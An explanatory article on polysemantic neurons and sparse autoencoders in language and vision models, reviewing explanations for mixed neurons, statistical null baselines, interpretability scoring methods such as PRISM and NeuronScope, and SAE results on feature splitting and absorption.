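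One can invent a chain between almost any two words afterwards. Kenya is known for marathon runners, and running can be an occupation, so one could claim that a neuron spread from countries to plumbers by that route. To be more than an after-the-fact story, recursive generalization has to make predictions that arbitrary packing doesn't. According to Cammarata, if a network packs features together merely because they don't interfere, it could have done so in many almost equally good ways, and you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other groups from knowing one of them.

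This suggests three tests:

- **Training history.** Under recursive generalization, each new group should be close to something that already activates the neuron. Under arbitrary packing, a new group can be unrelated to all of it.
- **Guessing the second group.** Show a judge one group from a neuron, along with its real second group and several taken from other neurons. Arbitrary packing predicts that the judge will do little better than chance.
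- **Size.** If a layer gets more neurons, a broad neuron should split into narrower relatives, such as different kinds of car. Under packing, the groups that separate would be unrelated.

Cammarata reports evidence of the first and third kinds. He retrained InceptionV1, followed the least understandable neurons he could find, and saw their responses spread to what he considered reasonably related features. He also trained improved versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had a single neuron that covered many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

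Cammarata ran a more extreme experiment on one early layer of InceptionV1, reducing it from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons was still understandable, although the superposition hypothesis might seem to predict that they would be too mixed to interpret. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered various kinds of circle.

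This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the toy model, only rare features share dimensions, and a network with too few dimensions leaves out some common features. Curves and circles are common in photographs, so superposition theory doesn't clearly predict that a layer full of them will pack unrelated features together. Rare features, such as particular phrases or people's names, would test the theory more strictly.

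The training histories would also be more convincing if someone who didn't know the hypothesis judged which things were "close" to each other, because closeness is a matter of opinion. Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its main idea as a working hypothesis. According to a 2026 Newsroom America report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

### Collisions at the start of training

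Two features can also end up in the same neuron by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, the team's preliminary report, explains how this happens in a network much like the toy model. There are n features and m neurons, and the training data presents one feature at a time. The main addition is a penalty on activations, with strength λ. Before training, all the weights are random, so each feature has small weights to every neuron. If W_i is the list of weights for feature i and w is one of them, then, leaving aside interference from other features, the size of w changes at a rate of

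(1 − ‖W_i‖²)|w| − λ.

The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the second shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

Nothing prevents the same neuron from starting with the largest weight for two features. For any given pair of features, the probability of this is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

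n(n − 1) / 2m ≈ n² / 2m.

Whether the two features keep sharing the neuron depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs are the same, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights until the neuron represents at most one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false reading, as in the toy model, so training does not push the features apart. Half of all collisions are harmless in this way, so about n²/4m neurons should end up representing two features.

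| Features | Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 64 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 4 |

The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results agreed well with the formula. Adding neurons is an inefficient remedy. By this formula, a network with 256 features needs more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one, even though 256 would be enough to remove any need for superposition.

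This mechanism doesn't easily produce the invented list of four groups. Two features that share a neuron in this network are at opposite ends of its range, so a top-token list would show only one of them. The report suggests that features could also share a neuron with the same sign if the context always tells them apart. Even then, four features rarely share a neuron when there are plenty of neurons. If each feature is initially assigned to a neuron at random, and there are as many neurons as features, about 1.9% of neurons get four or more features. With four times as many neurons as features, about one in 7,500 do.

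Accidents of training are also no more likely to combine related groups, such as countries and US states, than unrelated ones, such as countries and Korean text or countries and semicolons. If mixtures of places and people turned out to be more common than other mixtures, accidents alone couldn't explain the difference.

Commenters on the report objected that two features can share a neuron with opposite signs without raising the loss, because the training data never contains both at once. One commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together and training lasted long enough. The team agreed that this was worth testing, but replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together. The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension partly supports both sides. When rare features share a dimension, the loss rises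 only slightly, so training pushes them apart very weakly.

Unlike most ordinary language models, the team's network also has a penalty on activations, and this penalty makes its neurons a privileged basis. According to Shi and colleagues, noise during training can also preserve accidental sharing.

Training the same model again from different random weights is one way to look for accidental pairings of features. These pairings should change, while groups that share a category should tend to reappear. But pairings can also change under superposition, because a model can pack features in many good ways. The report suggests that it could help to copy a mixed neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights, and continue training. If the neuron was mixed only by accident, each copy might take over one of the features.

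### When the groups appear

The order in which features form during training could help distinguish these explanations. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that most features begin to form around a particular point in training. This fits the accidental collision account, in which many features compete for neurons at the same time. The paper also reports that more complex features appear later, which fits recursive generalization, where a simple pattern such as "iy" has to come before "do it yourself". But the study tracked directions found by a tool related to the SAE, so it doesn't show when a particular neuron acquired each of its meanings.

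To investigate how a neuron came to respond to both countries and occupations, one could run the same text through copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. If "Baker" activated the neuron before "plumber" did, growth by association would become more plausible. If the mixture was an accident, the neuron should already respond unusually strongly to both groups before training.

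## Telling a polysemantic dimension from noise

All the explanations so far assume that the groups on a mixed list are real. But twenty unconnected tokens will often contain a few that seem to belong together, and a reader who is looking for groups will find them. There are three possibilities:

- The dimension responds to several groups, and the same groups come back when someone makes a new list from new text.
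- It responds to one group, and the other tokens are strays that a new list would replace with different strays.
- It has no groups at all, and any order in the list is the reader's.

Telling a polysemantic dimension from noise requires a null baseline, which is the result to expect when there is nothing to find. The choice of baseline matters because the most obvious one is far too easy to beat.

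### Three states on one list

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 50 of them are names of US states, and a dimension's top 20 is a random draw. Each place on the list then has a probability of 0.001 of going to a state, and the probability of at least *j* states is roughly

C(20, j) × 0.001ʲ,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* places out of 20. Few people look at only one dimension and one category, though. The last column of the table gives the expected number of such finds in a search of 768 dimensions for 1,000 categories of the same size.

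| States in the top 20 | Probability for one list | Expected finds in the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1.9 in 10,000 | About 140 |
| 3 or more | 1.1 in a million | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 5 in a billion | 0.004 |

Three states on one list would be remarkable if someone had picked the dimension and the category beforehand, but a search of this size should turn up about one such case by chance. Four would be hard to explain by chance even in a search this large, while a pair is no evidence of a real pattern.

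The larger a category is, the more of its members must appear on the list to distinguish a pattern from chance. If 500 tokens are first names, three or more of them appear on about one random list in 1,000. A reader who chooses the category after seeing the list has in effect tested every category they might have thought of, possibly far more than 1,000.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result from a BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions of variation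 in its layers correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove these correlations. The paper's larger concern is effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would produce.

### Why random words are the wrong comparison

Mixed lists can easily have that second problem. The calculation above treats tokens as independent, but related tokens have similar vectors, so their values on any axis are correlated.

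As a rough calculation, suppose the 50 states have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one another, as Texas and Ohio did in the earlier example, and all other tokens are unrelated. To reach the top 20 of 50,000 tokens on a random axis, a token needs a value about 3.35 standard deviations above average. Because the states' values are correlated, the probability that at least three of them make the list is about 1 in 500, more than 1,500 times the probability for independent tokens. If the whole vocabulary consisted of 1,000 groups as similar as this one, an average of about two groups would each have at least three tokens on a random axis's list.

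Real vocabularies are less tidy, but the conclusion should carry over: two or three clean, unrelated groups may be just what a meaningless axis produces. The fair comparison is with random directions in the same space:

1. Choose a score before looking at any list, such as the number of categories from a fixed set that have at least three members in the top 20.
2. Compute the score for the dimension.
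3. Draw 999 random directions, run the same text through the model, and compute the score for each.
4. Count the random directions that score at least as high as the dimension, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

For an MLP neuron, the random directions should go through the same nonlinear function, since a function that sets most values to zero changes the list by itself. Even then, we would expect about 38 of 768 dimensions with nothing special about them to pass at p < 0.05 by chance.

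In the BERT study, annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 25 sets of one kind and 33 of the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so a modest advantage for either kind would have gone unnoticed.

A dimension that fails this test can still have real groups that recur in every list. The failure undermines the idea that its axis has a special role, and would be more surprising for an MLP neuron than for a residual stream coordinate.

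Two baselines that need less computation are random sets of words and shuffled activations. Shuffling gives each of the dimension's values to a random token, so the top 20 is again a random draw and has the same weakness as the first calculation. *PhysSAE* (2026) met this problem outside language models, when looking for physical concepts in networks that solve equations over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across locations destroys its smoothness, so every smooth concept in the study passed the shuffling test easily. The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from those networks.

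### Readable latents in untrained models

An untrained language model is a harder baseline to beat, because it keeps the architecture and the text and removes only what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

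- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding tables left in place;
- a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a stable identity.

For 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description of each from the examples that activated it most strongly. The model then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

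The control scored close to chance. The other untrained versions often scored about as well as the trained model, and in Pythia 6.9B their curves overlapped with the trained model's. Standard measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations also did not differ clearly between the versions in many settings. The scores differed more in the smallest models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer models.

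In a model with entirely random weights, one latent in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". Others fired on "Christian", "papers" or "trainers". These examples suggest that the SAE was recovering individual tokens. A random network still gives each token its own vector and passes it on in a scrambled but recognisable form, so an SAE can find the token again. The descriptions of the latents weren't good either. The one for the "Stark" latent was about people or entities with authority over something.

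A simple measure did separate the models. Let p_t be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t across its top examples. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on is zero if it fires on one token and about 3 if it fires equally on twenty (with natural logarithms). Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomized ones. Only the trained models had latents that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions, which means they responded to many different tokens for a reason someone could put into words. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs succeeded on trained models, not that they failed. All their language model evidence comes from the Pythia family.

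Twenty copies of "Stark" in a top-token list are therefore very weak evidence that the model learned anything. A list with many different states is stronger evidence, because "Ohio" and "Nebraska" have unrelated vectors in a model with random embeddings. That advantage disappears if the baseline keeps the trained embeddings, in which the states are already similar before the first layer. The fully random model is the better baseline for testing whether training produced the groups, and the one with trained embeddings is better for testing whether a particular layer produced them.

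In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, each latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Latents from this version scored 0.88 on how well a description predicted which texts activated them, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

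The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma-2 2B, the main model in the study, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent can therefore go from a similarity of about 0.02 with a feature's direction to 0.6, which leaves plenty of room to learn the feature.

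A stricter version fixed each latent's input weights at random values, so that training could adjust only its threshold and its output. About 30% of these latents still scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The description of one of them, words for kindness and other good qualities in people, sounds like a real discovery. Since this setup is close to the random-direction test above, it suggests that perhaps a third of random directions in a real model will look fairly interpretable, while ordinary SAEs do much better on average.

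### A second corpus and weaker activations

Making a new list from different text guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, and it also has a statistical advantage. A researcher can use the first list to form a hypothesis, such as "this dimension responds to US states", and the second list to test only that hypothesis. The test then needs no correction for the 768,000 comparisons in the original search. Under the simple calculation, the probability of even two states appearing on the second list by chance would be only 0.0002.

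Testing new members of the group as well as new text is better still. If the first list contains Ohio and Nebraska, researchers can check whether Utah and Vermont also have high values. If "plumber" was on the list by accident, related words such as "welder" and "electrician" should have ordinary values.

A random direction can pass both checks, since it also ranks the same tokens near the top each time and gives related tokens similar values. Getting the same top tokens again therefore rules out a sampling fluke but doesn't show that the dimension differs from a random direction.

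The next step is to look at lower activations as well as the highest ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided the activations of each unit in vision networks into several ranges and labelled each range separately. The researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic, compared with 31% in an earlier study that looked only at the highest activations. Some of the increase is probably real, but a unit with several labels also has more chances to receive an unrelated one, and the paper suggests that some of its weaker labels may result from how it divided the range.

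*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts often occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range. In most of the polysemantic GPT-2 neurons it shows, the activations for each concept form a rough bell curve with its own average and limited overlap with the others. In at least one neuron, though, the curves overlap completely, so activation strength doesn't help tell the concepts apart.

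Noise is also most likely at low activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures this with an intruder test, in which a judge sees several texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For 56 latents, people were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with examples from the highest tenths of the activation range. Accuracy fell at lower activations but stayed well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75%.

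The test needs no description, so it avoids the problem of badly written ones. But a middling score is ambiguous. Suppose a perfect judge sees four activating examples and one intruder, picks whichever text doesn't resemble any other, and guesses if several qualify. The expected accuracy depends on the number of equally common groups:

| What the latent responds to | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
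| One group | 100% |
| Two unrelated groups | 75% |
| Four unrelated groups | 46% |
| No groups | 20% |

A latent whose activating examples fall into four clearly distinct groups would therefore look like one with a single vague theme. Telling them apart requires checking whether the judge does better when all the activating examples come from the same group.

### Predicting new activations

A description of the groups should predict how the dimension responds to text that wasn't used to write the description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests this with several measures, including *clarity* and *purity*. For clarity, a language model writes new texts that fit the description, and the score is high if they activate the dimension more than ordinary text does. For purity, a language model rates whether natural texts sampled from across the dimension's activation range fit the description,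 and the score is high if nearly all the texts with the strongest activations fit.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to countries and occupations, but its description mentions only countries. New texts about countries will activate it strongly, so clarity can be close to 1. But half of the strong activations in natural text will be on occupations, so purity will be about 0.5. If the description covers both groups, purity should rise to nearly 1. Puri and colleagues allow a dimension to have several meanings, as long as the description covers everything it responds to.

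Many common tests measure something closer to clarity than to purity. In one popular method, a language model predicts the activations from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. For a layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top 10% of descriptions by this score had only slightly better clarity than average, and worse purity. A search for the best-described neurons could therefore favour polysemantic neurons whose descriptions leave out one of their meanings.

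Low purity alone doesn't establish polysemanticity. One neuron in the study reacts strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which sounds like one group plus noise. Another has low purity even though its description captures the main concept, and the researchers call it clearly polysemantic. To tell the two cases apart, one has to check whether the activations that the description missed form groups of their own.

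### Counting meanings with PRISM

Several methods try to find those groups automatically. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts that activate a dimension and describe each group separately:

1. Run the model over web text cut into excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the dimension's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these averages.
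3. Use a second model to turn each excerpt into a vector that reflects its meaning.
4. Divide the vectors into five clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre.
5. Give the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster to a language model, which writes a short description.

The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score indicates many meanings. The descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Seven people also rated how varied the descriptions were in eight examples, and their ratings mostly agreed with the score.

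To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write ten texts for each one and measured how well the dimension's activations separated those texts from 1,000 random texts. They used about 60 dimensions from each of four models. The table shows the average AUC.

| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE latents | Gemma SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
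| Best earlier method, one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last row, where PRISM clearly scores higher on neurons. But the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt, even if all five are guesses. The preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a control in which the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons. These descriptions averaged 0.52, but the best of five reached 0.65, slightly above the earlier method's score with real descriptions. PRISM's 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65. The gain is still sizeable and shows that at least one description per neuron usually captures something real, though PRISM's average score, also 0.65, shows that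 many of the others don't.

This also affects the polysemanticity score, which can't distinguish five real meanings from five failed descriptions. In Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often nearly as different from one another as descriptions of five random neurons. But the average Llama description predicted activations hardly better than chance, so the descriptions may differ because most of them are wrong, rather than because the neurons are extremely polysemantic.

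The same control helps in interpreting weak activations. For GPT-2 XL, descriptions based on the top quarter of activations did as well as those based on the top 1%. The best of five descriptions based on the bottom quarter scored 0.69, close to the 0.65 for descriptions of other neurons. Clusters of weak activations may therefore contain little more than arbitrary text.

Another problem is that *k*-means divides any set of texts into five clusters, whether they contain one meaning, ten or none. The researchers expect a monosemantic dimension to get five similar descriptions, which the score would reflect. This works for an SAE latent in Gemma whose five descriptions are nearly all about time. It works less well for a neuron with two meanings, because *k*-means will split one of them between clusters. When the researchers raised the number of clusters, the best description improved and the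 average one got worse. They acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, the descriptions may miss some of a dimension's concepts, even the most important ones.

### Counting meanings with NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* uses clustering to estimate how many meanings a neuron has, instead of fixing the number in advance. One language model writes several loose explanations of the neuron from its top examples, and another splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. The last stage rewrites each explanation up to five times and keeps the version whose predicted activations have the highest correlation with the neuron's real activations on other text.

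| Model | Meanings per neuron, by layer | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The main baseline is the same method without the rewriting stage, so the table shows that rewriting helps, but not that several explanations predict better than one. The counts are also not typical of a whole layer, because the study used only the 200 most often active neurons in each layer.

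HDBSCAN determines the number of groups, but the result depends on the minimum group size. In this study the minimum was two, so two similar sentences are enough to count as a "meaning". The method also clusters sentences about the neuron rather than the texts that activate it, so a wordier explanation can produce more meanings.

The published examples suggest that this inflates the counts. One Llama neuron gets six explanations, including the "#" that starts a comment, the beginning of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code. These overlap heavily, and a programmer might say the neuron detects certain places in source code. Another neuron gets three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each of the first two falls within the next. An older method had described the same neuron as responding to particular US cities, including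 Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater, Auburn and Orono. These cities and Rolla all have universities, so "American college towns" would probably cover them with a single narrow meaning.

Both methods would be more informative with a null baseline for the number of meanings they count. If they also found five meanings in each random direction from the same layer, a count of five would not distinguish a neuron from a random direction.

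### The tests on one mixed list

Consider again the list "Portugal, Ohio, plumber, Kenya, Denise, Nebraska, carpenter, Marcus". After removing ambiguous words such as "carpenter", one could run the tests in order. The three main explanations predict different results:

| Test | No structure | One broad category, such as details that identify a person | Four unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New list from other text | Different, unconnected tokens | The same groups, plus ages, surnames and nationalities | The same four groups |
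| New members: Peru, Utah, welder, Alice | Ordinary values | High values | High values |
| Related things outside the four groups, such as "aged 43" or "Dr" | Ordinary values | High values | Ordinary values |
| Weaker activations | No theme | More identifying details | The four groups, perhaps at different strengths |
| Purity of a description that names only countries | Close to 0 | Low | About 0.25 if the groups are equally common |
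| Purity of the best description | Low | High with one general label | High only if the label names all four groups |

The four groups should reappear whether the dimension represents a broad category or a real mixture, so the third row is the most useful for telling these two explanations apart. An intermediate result is also possible, in which countries and states reappear on every list but occupations and first names don't. The dimension would then respond to places, and "plumber" and "Marcus" would be noise.

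If all four groups pass, a researcher still has to compare the dimension with random directions in the same layer. If many of those directions also yield four stable groups, the dimension is polysemantic by the usual definition, but only in the way that almost any axis through that space would be. If hardly any do, something in the model or its training probably put those four groups together on that dimension.

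## Splitting a mixed dimension into separate features

When a dimension responds to several real groups, its value alone isn't enough to tell them apart, as the pentagon of five features in two dimensions showed. The other dimensions in the same activation vector can resolve the ambiguity, and a sparse autoencoder takes the whole vector as input.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of latents f, using the formula given earlier. In the original design its nonlinear function is a ReLU, so no latent is ever negative. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents:

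x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where d_i is the direction that belongs to latent *i* and b is a learned offset. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once. The researcher chooses the penalty's strength, λ, but does not specify which features the SAE should learn. People work out what a latent means after training, usually from its top-token list.

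The pentagon also shows why the penalty matters. Suppose training has already found the five directions, and "Texas" activates only the state feature, at full strength, so its activations are (0.31, 0.95).

1. The encoder measures the activations along each direction, adds a negative offset and applies the ReLU. With suitable weights, as in the earlier calculation, this leaves the state latent at 1 and the other four at 0.
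2. The decoder multiplies the state direction by 1, which gives back (0.31, 0.95).
3. The error is zero and the penalty is λ.

The country and first-name latents, each at a strength of 1.62, can also rebuild the same activations exactly. Their combined penalty is 3.24λ, which is higher than the penalty for the state latent alone, so training selects the state latent. Five unknown strengths can't normally be worked out from two numbers, but they can be here because most of them are zero.

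| Token | First dimension | Second dimension | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1.00 | 0.00 | Countries |
| Texas | 0.31 | 0.95 | US states |
| plumber | 0.31 | −0.95 | Occupations |

All three tokens raise the first dimension, but each activates a different latent. In a real layer, a token usually activates several latents. "Texas" in a football report might activate one for US states, one for sports writing and one for the first word of a team's name, and the decoder would add their directions.

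An SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by making its directions longer and its latents smaller, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes latents too weak. If the right strength for a latent is s, the loss (s − f)² + λf is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest latents for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero when it is below a learned threshold.

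### The 2023 results

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. They mostly studied one SAE with 4,096 latents.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron whose activations best match the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny share. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would probably not have noticed that the layer represents Arabic.

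To see whether this was typical, one of the researchers rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which, using samples from the whole activation range, not only the top. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This was one person's judgement of 162 units, but an automated test gave a similar result. A language model read a description of each unit and predicted whether the unit promoted a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so the consistent effects on output are good evidence that the latents reflect something the model uses.

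In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the residual streams of small Pythia models. They scored each latent by the correlation between its real activations and those a language model predicted from a description of the latent. In the early layers, latents scored far better than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. Single coordinates scored no better than random directions, as in the BERT study.

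The absolute scores were modest. For the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, they were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may partly explain this, especially in late layers, where a latent is often easier to explain by its effect on the output.

In both studies the SAE also lost information. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. So even if every latent has one meaning, the latents may leave out part of what the layer does.

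### Larger dictionaries give different parts

Bricken and colleagues also found that a latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several in a larger one, a pattern they call feature splitting. Their 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while their 4,096-latent dictionary has three. One responds most strongly to letters, one to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes readable text.

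Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a single-digit token won't begin with a digit. The split therefore reveals a distinction that the model makes. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is some ideal set of fine-grained features and that a smaller dictionary summarizes it.

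Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of features. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increased the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

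Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Other latents were finer versions of those in the smallest SAE. Some resembled several of the smallest SAE's latents at once, which suggests that they had merged features instead of splitting them.

The sparsity penalty can favor merging features that occur together. Suppose the activation for "Texas" in a football report combines a state direction and a sports direction, perpendicular to each other and each at strength 1. Representing them with two separate latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "US state in sports writing", pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. With enough latents, an SAE can lower its loss by learning such combinations even if the model represents the two features separately.

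To look for latents that combine several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It used about four parts to represent each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest could be error, or it could be what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein.

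A latent with a clean top-token list can still miss clear examples of its concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this failure as "absorption", in which a more specific latent activates in its place. If a dictionary has one latent for US states and another for Texas, the Texas latent can include the state direction, and the state latent can then stay at zero on "Texas". The state latent's top-token list would look monosemantic but omit Texas. According to the paper, changing the size or sparsity of the SAE doesn't solve this.

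The number of latents that respond to "Texas" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

### One neuron and 475 latents

We can also start from the latents and find which neurons they use. Each latent's direction has one weight per neuron, and the latent aligns best with the neuron that has the largest weight. A forum study did this for a small two-layer model trained on simple children's stories, using an SAE with 32,768 latents. Many neurons were the best match for only a handful of latents, but neuron 703 was the best match for 475, including latents for "Once upon a time", excitement, verbs ending in "-ing" and various objects.

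Neuron 703 does not necessarily have 475 meanings, because some neuron always has the largest weight in a latent, however small that weight is. In a random direction over 4,096 neurons, the best-aligned neuron typically accounts for less than half a percent of the direction's squared length. For most latents in the study, the ten largest weights together covered less than half of the squared length. The latents that depended most on neuron 703 were harder to interpret than the easiest ones, which depended little on it.

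The count also depends on the dictionary. If an SAE splits one feature into twenty similar latents, all twenty will probably have the same best-aligned neuron, so a larger dictionary would give a larger count for the same neuron.

Still, 475 latents is far more than an even split would give. A layer like this has a few thousand neurons, so the average is around ten latents per neuron. Neuron 703 may contribute to an unusual number of features, or its values may vary more than those of other neurons. In that case, many latents would need a large weight on neuron 703 whatever they represent, because an SAE minimises squared error and so must reconstruct the neurons with the largest values accurately. Rescaling every neuron to the same spread and training the SAE again would help distinguish these explanations.

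### Do clean latents show that the model used superposition?

Both 2023 papers present SAEs as a way to take features out of superposition, but clean latents alone don't show that the features were in superposition to begin with. An SAE with two latents could also separate countries from occupations in the earlier example of turned axes, which involves no superposition.

Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has dimensions got about the same interpretability scores as larger ones. High scores alone are therefore not evidence of superposition.

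The number of latents is a better argument for superposition. Of the 4,096 latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 never activated and 292 hardly ever did, which leaves 3,636 for a layer of 512 neurons. Without superposition, the layer could have at most 512 features, so each would have to split into about seven latents on average. That is conceivable, since base64 alone splits into three. But seven is a high average, and many latents have distinct effects on the output. It seems more likely that the layer has more features than neurons, though nobody has shown how many of the latents are fragments of the same feature.

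Statistical evidence also supports the idea that activations are sums of a few directions out of many. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that an SAE's directions compress activations more efficiently than principal components or random directions with matching variances and correlations. As the paper notes, this doesn't guarantee that a person could interpret those directions.

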